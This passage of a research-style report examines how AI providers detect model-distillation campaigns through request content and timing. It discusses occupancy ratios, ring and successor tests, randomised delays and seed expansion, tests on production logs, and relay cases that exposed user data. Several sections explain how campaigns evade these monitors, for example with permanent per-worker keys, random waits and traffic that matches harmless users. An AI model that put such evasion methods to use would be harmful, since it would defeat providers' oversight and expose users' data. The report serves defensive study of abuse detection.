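Hiding does not always reduce what the student learns. Khilar repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a student that could already solve such problems and mainly had to learn the expected answer format. It gained 9.8 points from 100 maths requests and no more from 900, and padding made no measurable difference. Distillers presumably care most about skills that their own models lack, and hiding should reduce those gains more. But the only clear evidence of such a loss on chat traffic comes from one very small student and school maths.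 The similar loss of accuracy in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* was in classifying film reviews.

Even when detection is fast, the distiller benefits from the data it has already collected. The plain campaign typically triggered its first alarm in the first week, when the student would already have gained 8.8 points. Under the stricter rule that takes three weeks, the student would have gained 12.7 points. For the padded campaign and hollowed selection, the first alarm also typically came in the first week, when the student would have gained 5.6 points. A distiller that needs millions of exchanges would have a much smaller share of its data after a week, so early detection should matter more for large campaigns than for the small ones in this experiment.

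### Finding the rest of a campaign from a few known accounts

Request content is much more useful once the provider has identified some campaign accounts by other means. The provider can then rank all other accounts by how similar their fingerprints are to those of the known accounts in the hollowed matrix. This method, called seed expansion, avoids the hardest part of the problem because the known accounts already give the direction to search in. A class of students with the same homework may form a tighter group than the campaign, but its fingerprints reflect a different subject.

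Khilar tested this on populations of 2,500 to 10,000 accounts, again with 50 in the campaign. Given 15 of the campaign accounts (30%), the method added the 50 accounts most similar to them. The enlarged list contained 96 to 100% of the campaign. In the same populations, hollowed selection without seeds almost never found the campaign. The average cosine similarity between campaign accounts' fingerprints was about 0.6, which makes the accounts easy to recognise once the provider knows some of them.

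At least 15 of the 50 accounts added to the list belonged to innocent customers, because only 35 campaign accounts were left to find. Khilar also gave the method the campaign's size. Without that information, a real provider would have to guess where to cut off the ranking, and adding 200 accounts instead of 50 would have included at least 165 innocent ones.

The seed accounts could come from a shared payment card or a stolen API key. Content can then help separate a proxy service's customers, since a laboratory's accounts should resemble each other more than they resemble those of a student who bought access from the same reseller. This only works if the laboratory's requests dominate some of the accounts. If the service sends each request through a random account, every account carries a similar mixture of customers' requests, and the fingerprints describe the service's whole customer base.

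A content alarm could also supply the seeds, but it flags 12 to 31% of the campaign, and Khilar reports results for the expansion only when it starts from 30%. The flagged accounts are also the ones that Khilar's later paper describes as identifiable from their questions. Other accounts in the campaign may do different work. If some send maths problems and others ask the model to grade answers, their fingerprints point in different directions, and expanding from the first set would probably miss the second.

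## Finding coordinated accounts from the timing of their requests

A single program can send the requests for every account in a campaign, even when the accounts ask about unrelated subjects. The program selects an account for each request, and this selection affects when requests arrive. In *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar tests how much a provider can learn from the start and end times of requests alone. Timing mainly helps to find the rest of a campaign's accounts after a shared payment card or a content test, such as the one Khilar ran on chat traffic, has identified a few of them.

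### Workers, keys and dispatchers

Collection software usually runs several workers at once. Each worker runs in a closed loop, which means it sends a problem, waits for the whole answer, saves it and then sends the next problem. In an open loop, the sender doesn't wait for answers. Because the worker waits, each of its requests begins shortly after its previous answer ends. If it switches to another API key for its next request, an answer ends on one key and a request starts on another moments later. In the examples here, every key belongs to a separate account, so a link between keys is also a link between accounts.

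Dispatchers, which choose the key for each request, are common in ordinary programming. Khilar, for example, cites users of open-source coding tools who want automatic key rotation to avoid hitting request limits. The provider sees only the keys, not the dispatcher, but most ways of choosing keys leave a detectable pattern in the requests.

| How the dispatcher chooses a key | Trace in the provider's logs |
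|---|---|
| At random for each request | The keys take turns, and the total number of active requests stays steady |
| From one list, with a counter that all workers share | Activity moves along the list of keys in order |
| From a list, with a separate counter for each worker | Each key has a regular successor |
| The same key until the provider refuses a request, then the next | Another key becomes active just after a refusal |
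| One permanent key for each worker | None that links the keys |

### Taking turns instead of acting together

Social networks have long found fake accounts by looking for ones that act at the same time. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) searched Facebook for groups of users who had liked the same Pages, with all the likes for each Page falling within a short period. Spammers find it hard to control many accounts, so they use the same few to promote one customer after another.

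*Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) extended this to logins, photo uploads and other actions. Its system counts two actions as a match if they share a target or an IP address and happen within a set period, such as an hour. It then groups accounts with a high proportion of matching actions. In one month at Facebook and Instagram, it found over two million malicious accounts. Security staff confirmed more than 99% of the accounts in a sample they inspected.

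Another approach starts from known accounts. Li, Martinez and colleagues (*In a World That Counts*, 2015) began with known YouTube spammers and searched for other accounts that commented on the same videos at about the same time. Reviewers agreed with 98% of the results.

These detectors have fewer signals to use against a distillation campaign. Its requests have no public target like a Page or a video, and residential proxies can give every account its own IP address. Its accounts may not act together either. If eight workers share 40 keys and each worker sends one request at a time, at most eight keys are in use at once, so when one key becomes active, another has usually just stopped sending requests.

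Anthropic suspected load balancing in DeepSeek's traffic but has not published the timestamps. The accounts may have taken turns, as accounts behind a load balancer often do, or they may have been active at the same time. A provider would need a different test for each pattern.

### The occupancy ratio

A key's occupancy is the number of its requests in progress at a given moment. To measure turn-taking, Khilar compares how much the total for a group of keys varies with how much the individual keys vary:

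R = Var(N) / Σ Var(X_i)

Here X_i is the occupancy of key *i*, and N is the total for the group. R is about 1 if the keys belong to unrelated customers, because their variances add, and lower if the keys take turns, because their rises and falls cancel.

Suppose eight workers share 40 keys. Each worker is waiting for an answer 80% of the time and picks a key at random for each request. The number of requests one worker has in progress has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the total for eight independent workers has a variance of 1.28. Each key has an average of 0.16 requests in progress, with a variance of about 0.157. The variances of the 40 keys add up to about 6.27, so R is 1.28 / 6.27, or about 0.20. If the keys belonged to 40 unrelated customers whose individual activity varied just as much, the variance of the total would also be about 6.27, and R would be 1.

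For *M* keys and workers that are busy a fraction *p* of the time, the general result is

R = (1 − p) / (1 − p/M)

If the eight workers never paused, exactly eight requests would always be in progress, so the total would not vary and R would be 0. An R well above 1 means the keys tend to be busy at the same time, which Khilar calls bunching.

If a dispatcher uses each key for a minute before switching to another, its keys look independent over a few seconds, and the turn-taking appears only over several minutes. Khilar therefore also calculates R after subtracting the average of each short block of time, and compares the results for blocks of different lengths.

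When heavy load slows the server, everyone's answers take longer, so unrelated keys are busy at the same time more often. This could in principle raise R and cause a false bunching alarm, but it can't make unrelated customers appear to take turns.

### Counting the workers

Timing can also reveal how many workers are behind a group of keys. Little's law, a standard result about queues, gives the number of workers *K* as

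K = λ × (D + G)

where λ is the number of requests per second, D is the average length of an answer and G is the worker's average pause before its next request. If a group sends two requests a second, and each worker spends three seconds on an answer and one second pausing, there must be 2 × 4 = 8 workers.

The provider can measure λ and D directly but has to estimate G. To do this, it counts how many more requests start shortly after an answer ends than the group's average rate would explain. Most of these extra requests come from workers returning after their pause. In two live tests with workers that were always busy, Khilar's estimates were within about 0.4 of the true number of workers. The law doesn't hold for agents that stop to run tools between requests, and in one of the tests the estimate for six such agents was 5.2.

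### Rings and successors

If all the workers share one counter, the first request goes to key 1, the next to key 2, and so on to the end of the list, and then the counter starts again. The busy keys at any moment are therefore close together on the list, so neighbouring keys are often busy at the same time, and the cluster moves steadily around the list. Khilar calls such a group of keys a ring.

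The provider can recover the order of the list by measuring how strongly each pair of keys tends to be busy together. It puts the results in a matrix, again with each key's similarity to itself removed. In a ring, the two strongest patterns in this matrix give each key a position on a circle. Khilar also derived the expected strength of the leading pattern from the lengths of the answers and the delays between keys. In three test groups, the prediction was within 3% of the measured value. An investigator who knows the order can predict which key the campaign will use next after a ban.

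When each worker cycles through the keys with its own counter, the busy keys don't form a single cluster. However, a worker that finishes on key 7 always continues on key 8, so requests on key 8 repeatedly start just after answers on key 7 end. Khilar's successor test measures how consistently each key is followed by the same other key in this way. To estimate how much of this could be chance, the test shifts each key's timeline by a random amount, which preserves the timing pattern within each key but removes any link to the timing of other keys.

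Refused requests can also reveal coordinated accounts, because some dispatchers immediately retry with another key when the provider rejects a request from a key that has exceeded its limit. In a live test, other keys in the same group started sending requests within 0.3 seconds of a refusal far more often than their normal activity would explain. The provider knows exactly when it refused the request, so it doesn't have to infer when the first key stopped.

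### The randomised-delay test

All of this evidence is observational, and two keys could match by coincidence. A provider can test a suspected link experimentally. For each request on a suspected key, it secretly simulates a coin toss and, on heads, delays the end of the answer by 150 milliseconds. If the same worker then sends its next request through another key, that request will also come later after heads than after tails. The timing of an unrelated customer's requests won't depend on the toss.

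The provider compares the average waiting times after heads and tails, then repeatedly reshuffles the recorded coin tosses and recalculates the difference. If only one reshuffling in a thousand gives a difference as large as the real one, chance alone would produce such a result about 0.1% of the time. The provider doesn't need a model of how customers normally behave, because it generated the randomness itself.

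In the live tests, the delay clearly linked groups whose busy workers moved to a new key for each request. None of the 50 groups of simulated human users in either of two runs gave a result below the 1% level. The test delayed each request by an average of 76 milliseconds, and under heavy load the median answer took 5.76 seconds instead of 5.69. A person reading the answer on screen would hardly notice, since only the last fragment is late, but a program that needs the complete answer has to wait for the full delay. Khilar recommends applying the test only to keys already under suspicion.

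A client can detect a pause at the end of an answer and correct for it. A delay spread over the whole answer is almost impossible to detect, but random waits of up to two seconds between requests still hid the link in a 36-minute test. Khilar calculates that a longer test could recover the link, after about 40 minutes for waits of up to two seconds and about 19 hours for waits of up to 15 seconds.

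### Ranking accounts from a few known ones

To expand a campaign from known accounts, Khilar scores every other active key in three ways:

- how often it is busy when the known keys are idle
- how often its requests start within a second of the known keys' answers ending, or the reverse
- how often it is busy at the same time as the known keys

The best score depends on the dispatcher. The method chooses a score by hiding each known key in turn and checking which score ranks it highest.

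Khilar measures a ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen campaign key ranks above a randomly chosen unrelated one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and a random one has 0.5. When 20% of a group's keys were known, ranking the remaining keys by timing gave an AUC of 0.92 to 1.00 within 20 minutes, both in a live test with 742 keys and among thousands of real accounts on a commercial service. According to Khilar, Anthropic says it often bans distillation accounts within two hours of their starting a campaign, so a ranking this fast could be useful.

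That range covers only four kinds of group, and one was a legitimate company. The other three chose keys at random, chose them using a code calculated from the task, or sent each request through two keys and kept the faster answer. In the live test, the score was only 0.79 to 0.81 for groups that switched keys after a refusal. It was 0.72 for a group whose keys formed a ring, because each key in a ring is linked mainly to its neighbours. In another test, the score was 0.5, no better than chance, for agents that kept one key for a whole task.

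A high AUC can still leave many unrelated accounts near the top of the ranking. At an AUC of 0.95, an average of 5% of unrelated accounts rank above a given campaign account, which is about 35 out of 700 but 5,000 out of 100,000. In a test with 703 keys, Khilar took as many keys from the top of the ranking as the group contained. Of these, 72% belonged to the group when the dispatcher chose keys at random, and 29% when it chose the least busy key. A large provider would have to combine the ranking with content or account records before acting.

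Even when half of the known accounts were innocent and had been included by mistake, the AUC fell by only 0.05 to 0.15.

### Tests on live servers

Khilar developed the detectors in simulation, then tested them on a small language model running on a single graphics processor. Several hundred simulated people used one key each, alongside groups with different dispatchers. In later runs, Khilar overloaded the server, added a second copy of the model and limited each key to 15 requests a minute.

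A classifier used the occupancy, ring and successor measurements to identify the dispatcher behind each group. With its code fixed in advance, it correctly classified all 12 groups in a repeat of the first full test, 11 of 12 on the overloaded server, and 12 of 12 with two copies of the model. The last run included five dispatchers that were not part of the design, and the classifier flagged all five as coordinated.

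These results show that the traces remain when a server performs poorly, but Khilar wrote all the campaigns and simulated all the customers. WildChat, the collection of real ChatGPT conversations used in the content tests, couldn't provide real customer timing because it doesn't record when users sent their messages.

### Three hours of production traffic

*A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) provides more suitable data. Its log covers 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users of Chutes, a platform that runs many developers' models, between April 2025 and April 2026. It records when each request started and finished, under an anonymous user code. Khilar used one hour of the log to finish the detectors, then ran them unchanged on two other hours. Each of the three hours contained between 1,611 and 3,069 accounts with at least ten requests.

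Nobody has identified any distillation campaigns in the log, so Khilar added 11 simulated groups to each hour, using the real lengths of answers from that hour. The classifier labeled 10 of the 11 correctly every time, but always mistook the group that kept each key for 60 seconds for one that chose keys at random. After Khilar reset the normal range of the occupancy ratio for each hour, the classifier also left at least 96% of randomly chosen groups of real accounts unflagged. The ring test needed a similar adjustment because a threshold that worked in one hour gave too many false alarms in another.

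The detectors also found real accounts that shared a dispatcher. In the first hour, 46 accounts completed between 183 and 191 requests each, nearly all to the same model. If a dispatcher had distributed those requests at random, the counts would typically have differed from their average by about 14. A shared counter explains the near-equal counts, and the classifier, which uses only timing, also labelled the group a relay that rotated through its keys. Another hour contained a similar relay of 56 accounts, but Khilar found it only by searching again among the heavier users after the planned search missed it.

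Neither relay is known to be abusive. Some open-source gateways rotate keys this way, and sharing accounts on Chutes may be legitimate. Another group consisted of 16 accounts that each sent 273 requests, all to different models and at the same moments. Someone was probably comparing models by sending each the same prompts.

### Searching without known accounts

Finding the 46-account relay required no known members. The same kind of blind search failed to find the simulated rings within an hour in all three hours of traffic. Even unrelated accounts are sometimes busy together by chance, and the more accounts there are, the more these coincidences obscure a real ring. The time needed to find one is roughly

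T = κ² N τ / θ²

where N is the number of accounts, θ is the strength of the ring's leading pattern, and τ is how long an account's activity typically stays correlated with itself. The factor κ allows for differences between accounts. Khilar measured it as 1.9 in simulated traffic but about 3.2 on Chutes, which makes the search almost three times as long.

For the 46-account relay, θ was 6.80 and τ was 5.3 seconds. Among 3,014 accounts the formula gives

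T = 3.2² × 3,014 × 5.3 / 6.80² ≈ 3,540 seconds

or 59 minutes, and the detector recovered the group after 60. The simulated rings were less busy, with a θ of about 2.7, so finding one among the same accounts would take over six hours. Khilar checked the formula against the relay only after finding it, though the value of κ came from a simulated ring.

On a service with 100,000 equally noisy accounts, even the busy relay would take about 33 hours to find. If the provider bans accounts within two hours and the campaign replaces them, the ring won't keep the same keys for that long. Blind search therefore works best against campaigns whose accounts stay open because nothing else has flagged them. Searching only the heavier users, as Khilar did for the second relay, shortens the wait.

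The blind search accounts for several of Khilar's failed predictions. Khilar recorded 68 predictions before running the experiments that tested them, and 52 held. This proportion does not measure the detectors' accuracy, because some predictions concerned simple checks and others counted twice because Khilar tested them under two conditions. The list is still useful because it makes failures as easy to find as successes.

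### What it costs to avoid a timing link

If each worker always uses its own key, and so never moves between accounts, the logs look exactly like those of several unrelated customers who each run one steady program. No timing test, including the randomised delay, can tell the two apart. The same is true of requests that arrive independently, at random moments, on random keys. Khilar proves that a test with a false-alarm rate of 1% could catch such campaigns at most 1% of the time.

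Hiding this way can slow a campaign, depending on the provider's limits. Khilar simulated a distiller with 40 keys against the real traffic from the two later hours. The table compares a campaign that gives each worker a permanent key with one that rotates through all 40.

| Workers | Limit per key | Speed kept with permanent keys |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15 requests a minute | 98–106% |
| 8 | 3 requests a minute | 55–61% |
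| 40 | 3 requests a minute | 83–87% |

Under the stricter limit, eight workers with permanent keys can send at most 24 requests a minute between them, and the other 32 keys go unused. With 40 workers, every key is in use and the loss is much smaller. A provider therefore gains most from a strict limit if it also makes it expensive to run many workers at once. Making each worker pause as long as a real person does would slow the distiller far more, leaving only 11 to 15% of the speed.

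The classifier still recognised the shared counter when the campaign added random waits of up to 30 seconds while rotating through the keys. Waits of that length slowed the campaign by between a third and a half in one of the two hours. Seed expansion was much more fragile. Waits of up to two seconds lowered its AUC for a shared counter from at least 0.91 on this traffic to 0.69. Seed expansion is therefore both Khilar's most useful method and the easiest to disrupt, and its value depends on distillers continuing to use unmodified standard software.

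Permanent keys also hurt the distiller because each account sends more of the campaign's requests. Suppose a content monitor's evidence against an account is 0.2 standard deviations after one request, grows with the square root of the number of requests, and triggers an alarm at 6 standard deviations. Each account can then send 900 requests before the alarm, so a campaign of 900,000 requests needs at least 1,000 accounts. Unless the campaign runs 1,000 workers, some workers will have to switch accounts, which links those accounts through the timing of their requests.

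This trade-off doesn't constrain a distiller that can afford the workers, and the largest proxy networks already keep thousands of accounts open at once. It also holds only if the provider can judge individual accounts well from their content, which rarely worked in Khilar's earlier tests on chat traffic.

### Legitimate shared dispatchers

The legitimate company in Khilar's tests spread its work over several keys, and the classifier gave it the same label as a campaign that chose its keys at random. Seed expansion found the company's keys more reliably than any campaign's, with an AUC of 1.00 in the live test. Expansion that starts from an innocent account can therefore lead the provider to a whole group of innocent accounts.

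When a company's keys all belong to one billing account, the provider already knows they are connected. Connections are harder to detect among resellers, teams that share credentials and other groups whose accounts have no official link. The software these groups use often shares keys by default. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) examined five open-source gateways that forward customers' requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, and none tied each customer to a particular provider key unless the operator changed the settings.

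If a provider has ten harmless groups of this kind for every campaign, about 9% of the groups found by blind search will be campaigns. Each hour of the Chutes log contained one rotating group among a few thousand active accounts. At that rate, a service with 100,000 active accounts would have roughly 30 to 60 such groups at a time. Khilar expects fewer at a provider that ties accounts to verified identities.

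Proxy services make the results even harder to interpret. A provider that starts from a laboratory's requests and looks for accounts with related timing will find the proxy's accounts, regardless of who is using them. But if the proxy forwards requests as its customers send them and picks a key at random for each one, the provider may find no timing link.

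## When the requests come from real customers

A distiller with customers of its own can forward their requests instead of writing convincing ones. The best-disguised campaigns in Khilar's tests ran short of questions that were both useful for training and typical of real users, but a company with a popular chatbot receives such questions all day. Khilar therefore regards forwarded requests as the hardest case for a detector, but didn't simulate them and calls simulating them the most important open experiment. The available evidence is a mathematical limit and the cases that Anthropic has published.

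### Four ways to use real people's questions

| Arrangement | Reported example | Who gets Claude's answer | What reaches the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared proxy network | Alibaba's second pool of accounts | Each customer gets its own | A laboratory's requests among other customers' |
| Live forwarding | Moonshot, DeepSeek | The user, while the laboratory can keep a copy | Users' requests, as they make them |
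| Replay | Xiaomi | Only the laboratory | Saved conversations, some time after they took place |
| Bought or collected transcripts | SenseTime, MiniMax | The user, while an intermediary keeps a copy | Requests from an intermediary's ordinary users |

A shared network gives the provider the most evidence, because the laboratory still writes its own requests and a content test may detect them. Suppose the laboratory supplies 5% of the network's requests and each account sends 100 a week. If the dispatcher picks accounts at random, each account carries about five of the laboratory's requests and 95 from other people. If the operator reserves accounts for its large customers, one account in 20 carries only the laboratory's requests, and these accounts are much easier to detect.

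With live forwarding, the requests are genuine. Anthropic reports that Moonshot sent some Kimi users' requests to Claude, mostly to the Opus models, displayed the answers as Kimi's and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek checked incoming requests for text that identified coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenCode, and sent some of those users' requests to Opus. Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, so these requests probably looked much like those of Anthropic's paying customers.

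Xiaomi answered its users with its own model, MiMo, saved the sessions, and later sent them to Claude to generate training data. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of MiMo-V2-Pro to attract developers whose sessions it could use, because most of the requests to Claude began just as the trial was ending. The timing supports the idea that Xiaomi used sessions from the trial, but it is weaker evidence of why Xiaomi offered the trial, since free trials are a common way to launch a product.

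When a user's conversation with MiMo is replayed to Claude, the user's second message responds to MiMo's first answer rather than Claude's. The user may ask to rename a function that Claude never wrote. A provider that keeps its own answers could look for such mismatches, though Anthropic hasn't said whether it does. Honest users also produce them when they switch models halfway through a conversation, so one mismatch is weak evidence. But a group of accounts in which nearly every conversation started with another model would be unusual.

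### The law-matching limit

Khilar proves a limit on detecting campaigns whose requests follow the same probability law as those of some harmless group. The result is called law matching.

Suppose such a harmless group appears in 200 of every 1,000 weeks without a campaign. The provider accepts false alarms in 1% of harmless weeks, which allows 10 alarms in the 1,000 weeks. Even if all 10 fall in the 200 weeks when the group is present, the detector flags the group only 5% of the time. A week with the campaign looks the same as a week with the group, so the detector can't flag the campaign more than 5% of the time either. In general,

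detection rate ≤ α / π

where α is the false-alarm rate per week and π is the share of harmless weeks in which the matching group appears. To catch half of the campaigns in this example, the provider would have to accept false alarms in at least 10% of harmless weeks. A better classifier that uses the same evidence can't get around this.

If the matching group is present every week, the limit falls to 1%, which is no better than raising alarms at random. A relay could come close to this by giving each of its users a separate account. If those users resembled the provider's own, their traffic would look like the ordinary questions from several thousand people that the provider sees every week.

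The proof requires the harmless group to match the whole campaign, including how its accounts relate to each other. Fifty accounts could each look like a student doing homework and still be recognisable together because no two of them ask about the same problem. The group must also be independent of the rest of the week's traffic. If the matching students appear only in exam season, when other customers' requests change too, a July week with a campaign won't look like a week with those students. Nobody has published a measurement of π for a real provider.

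The limit also depends on how long a period the provider judges at once. If the harmless group appears in 20% of weeks, independently from week to week, it appears in all three weeks of a three-week period only 0.8% of the time. A provider whose detector always recognised the pattern could therefore raise an alarm only after three such weeks in a row, which would catch every campaign that lasted that long and keep false alarms to 0.8% of three-week periods. Waiting doesn't help if the harmless group is present every week, such as a company whose app always forwards its users' requests through several accounts.

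Finally, the limit applies only to the evidence the test uses. Suppose a harmless group matches the campaign's requests in 20% of weeks, but only one such group in 50 also matches its payment records. For a test that examines both, π is 0.4%. Then α/π is above 100%, so the result no longer rules out reliable detection, though it doesn't guarantee that detection will be reliable. Khilar's two papers together give an example. The content tests nearly always missed the best-disguised campaign, but according to Khilar, timing would expose that campaign if it rotated through its keys in a fixed order.

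### The evidence that remains

A relay still needs accounts, and Anthropic considers those behind Moonshot's relay fraudulent. Most of them appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Anthropic says it uses metadata and irregular activity to find accounts in proxy networks, then tries to attribute the activity to an organisation instead of banning accounts one at a time. Account records can reveal such a network even when every request in it is genuine, but they can't show which exchanges a laboratory saved.

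If a relay doesn't give each user a separate account, requests from unrelated people are mixed in the same account. One account might send a question about Chinese contract law, a Python error and a Spanish school essay within an hour. Khilar suggests that this lack of coherence could reveal a relay. There is a hint of this in the chat data, where one simulated campaign consisted of randomly chosen requests from real users. A window with this campaign scored higher than a harmless one about 88% of the time, but the difference was too small to trigger an alarm. Khilar attributes part of the signal to the simulation filling each account with requests from many people, as a relay does if it picks accounts at random.

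Legitimate apps and aggregators also send many people's requests through one account. Such a mixture is more suspicious in an account registered to a single person, like the reseller's account behind the orthopoxvirus application.

Forwarded requests can also contain traces of another product, such as instructions telling the model that its name is Kimi, or messages in which the user calls it Kimi. The relay can remove its own instructions fairly easily, but removing every trace from users' messages, file names and pasted conversations is harder, and careless editing could change what the user asked. A customer who pastes in one of Kimi's answers for comparison would leave similar traces. Anthropic hasn't explained how it recognised the Kimi and DeepSeek requests, so we don't know whether it used them.

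Timing helps mainly when the relay's software uses its accounts in a regular order, because a relay that picks accounts at random can look like a set of unrelated customers.

A laboratory leaves much clearer evidence when it wants more than the answers its users see. Claude's API withholds the raw reasoning and returns a "thinking signature", a reference that lets Anthropic's system look up the reasoning in later requests. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references and used them in new sessions to make Claude write out the full reasoning. A legitimate program might also send an old reference when it reopens a saved conversation, but it would normally send the rest of that conversation too. A relay may also add instructions to its users' requests to elicit reasoning, and these can reveal the relay, especially if they are always the same, as in Alibaba's campaign.

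Xiaomi also needed Claude to prepare its data. Anthropic says Xiaomi had Claude reconstruct developers' software environments from transcripts, turn long conversations into cleaner exchanges, write both sides of new conversations and judge the quality of answers. Xiaomi wrote these requests itself, so the provider can look for them as it would in any other distillation campaign.

A laboratory could avoid leaving this evidence by keeping only what its users see. OpenAI's experiment with reasoning traces suggests that it might lose little by doing so.

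### Bought transcripts and laboratory-run proxies

According to Anthropic, the conversations SenseTime bought came from people who used Claude through intermediaries, such as apps and routing services, which logged the conversations and sold them.

Suppose a student asks Claude a question through a proxy service in March, and the operator sells the transcript to a laboratory in May. The provider logs the March exchange but not the sale, so its log would be the same if the operator had never sold the transcript. The provider therefore cannot tell from the log which exchanges a laboratory will later train on, and there is no separate campaign to detect.

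The provider can detect the resale of access, which happens on its own systems and leaves evidence such as false registrations and personal accounts with many users. Closing those accounts stops the supply of new transcripts but doesn't recover the ones already sold. It also cuts off many people who only wanted help with their code. If the intermediary is a legitimate app that quietly sells its logs, the provider won't find it by searching for fraudulent accounts.

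MiniMax reportedly set up a proxy service through a shell company. The service's customers ask their own questions, as they would through any other proxy, so an investigator would need company records or other outside evidence to establish who owns it. Even a complete log of the requests wouldn't show whether MiniMax trained on them.

A buyer of transcripts may still use the provider's model for other work. SenseTime used Claude to write the software for its distillation pipeline and to launch and monitor training runs. Anthropic may have learned of the purchases from this work, though it doesn't say so.

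### Harm to users

People who type something into Kimi may trust Moonshot with it, but they haven't agreed to send it to Anthropic. Moonshot's relay also used accounts from a proxy network, so the proxy operator may have been able to read and save the requests.

Some of the forwarded material was sensitive. One engineer gave Kimi internal code and working credentials from several large Chinese companies. Another user, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about one person from an archive covering hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. DeepSeek forwarded working credentials for a Russian government database and requests from engineers building a case management system for Chinese police. The harm therefore extends to people who never used either chatbot, such as the person in the surveillance data.

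Xiaomi's replays included names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users, in at least a dozen languages. Many of the sessions came through routing services popular in the United States and Europe, although Anthropic has no indication that they exposed Americans' data.

Anthropic's report is somewhat inconsistent about what users knew. Its general account says that laboratories forwarded requests without users' knowledge or permission, but its case study of Moonshot says that Anthropic doesn't know whether the company notified its customers. Investigating a relay exposes users further, because analysts may read conversations from people who never chose to deal with Anthropic. Warning those people is difficult because the registration details on the account aren't theirs.

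The relays have also led a Chinese regulator to investigate the companies. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* first reported the investigation. The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks* reports that officials interviewed executives and staff at DeepSeek's and Moonshot's offices because Beijing feared that military, policing and corporate information had reached the United States. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, adds that the regulator summoned all seven companies in Anthropic's report but did not focus on Alibaba, whose campaign was the largest. This fits a concern about leaked user data, since Anthropic didn't accuse Alibaba of forwarding its customers' requests. The regulator had not decided on any penalty by 22 September.

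Moonshot has denied that the gains in Kimi K3 came from distillation and credits changes to the model's architecture, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The Chinese Commerce Ministry has also rejected the American allegations, as Chen and Li reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) the day before Anthropic published the relay cases. Neither statement addresses whether Moonshot showed its users Claude's answers.

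林 (2026), in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, advises Taiwanese companies to ask an AI supplier which firms process their requests, when it switches to another model, where it stores their data and whether it trains on that data. 林 also recommends removing working passwords and credentials from test material. Removing them is the safer precaution, because a supplier that secretly relays requests may not answer the questions honestly.

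## Setting thresholds and testing the detector

Content and timing detectors both produce a score, and the provider must choose the threshold at which a score triggers an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more campaigns but also sends analysts many more harmless cases. To choose well, the provider needs to know how often the detector is right, which is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of the campaign accounts in real traffic.

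### Why past bans are a poor test set

Testing a new detector against the accounts already banned for distillation can be misleading, because those bans mostly cover campaigns the existing system could find. Suppose 1,000 accounts belong to campaigns and the provider has banned 400 of them. A new detector flags 900 of the 1,000, including 380 of the banned ones. If only banned accounts count as correct, the other 520 flags are scored as false positives, and the detector appears to be wrong more than half the time. A copy of the old system would flag all 400 and get a perfect score, although it misses the other 600.

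Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, simulated an AI service with several kinds of abuse, including distillation, to measure how poor labels affect a detector's score. The simulation produced both the true status of every user session and the labels a real safety team would have, which arrive late and contain errors. On a scale from 0 to 1, where a high score means that the detector finds most abusive sessions and few of its flags are wrong, the same detector scored 0.993 against the true labels and 0.313 against the safety team's. The first score doesn't show how well the detector would work on real traffic, because Lee wrote the simulator, but the size of the gap is a good reason to distrust tests that use a safety team's labels.

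Lee used simulation because providers don't publish such labels. Releasing them would reveal how much abuse got through, create legal risks and help attackers learn what the detectors catch.

Some bans are also wrong. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, for violations of every kind, along with 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans. The overturned bans were about 0.4% of all bans and 11% of appeals. The true share of wrong bans probably lies between the two, because many wrongly banned customers never appeal, and customers who appeal are presumably more likely to be innocent than those who don't. In the previous half-year, only about 3% of appeals succeeded (1,700 of 52,000). Anthropic may since have banned innocent customers more often or reviewed appeals more generously.

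Analysts could review a random sample of accounts instead, which would avoid the bias towards campaigns that the old system caught. But if campaign accounts make up 0.05% of the total, analysts would have to review 2,000 accounts to expect to find one. They might not recognise it, since a single campaign account can look ordinary.

### Planting campaigns in real traffic

Researchers make up for the missing list of campaign accounts by adding simulated campaigns to real traffic, as Khilar did with the chat log, so that they know exactly which accounts belong to the campaign. Running the detector on the same window of traffic without the campaign shows whether it would have raised an alarm anyway, in which case the alarm doesn't count as a detection.

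The result of a test with a planted campaign depends on how realistic the campaign is, and the surrounding traffic may not be harmless. When Khilar tested timing detectors on the Chutes log, one hour contained a real relay of 56 accounts. The detectors should not have flagged randomly chosen groups of heavy users. They flagged none of the 12 groups with no relay members, but 3 of the 10 with at least six relay members. Those three counted as false alarms even though the detectors had probably detected real coordination.

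A developer can check how far a detector has been fitted to its test data by freezing the whole design, including the rule for setting thresholds, and running it once on later traffic. In Khilar's development weeks, the version that scores up to 20 groups caught 36 to 42% of padded campaigns, almost as many as hollowed selection, which caught 44 to 48%. In the 17 weeks not used in development, it caught none, while hollowed selection did slightly better than before.

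Khilar also wrote down 184 predictions before running the experiments in the content study, and 74 of them failed. The only evidence of when the predictions were written is Khilar's own notebooks. For the Chutes test, Khilar recorded a cryptographic hash of the predictions before downloading the data, and a hash of the code before opening the data from the two test hours. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, so a reader can check that the released version matches the recorded one.

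Anyone testing a detector should report false alarms and detections at the same threshold and on the same traffic, and state whether they chose the threshold in advance. Khilar picked a threshold for the MMD test after seeing the traffic, so that it gave exactly 1% false alarms per window, and the test caught 58% of maths campaigns. A provider has to set the threshold before it sees the week's traffic. With a threshold set from past weeks, the same test raised more than ten times as many false alarms.

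### Why thresholds go out of date

Khilar first used early weeks to set thresholds that should have produced false alarms in 1% of harmless weeks, but the rate in later harmless weeks was 12%. Some users in the later weeks had more extreme habits than any user in the early weeks, and the general mix of questions had also changed.

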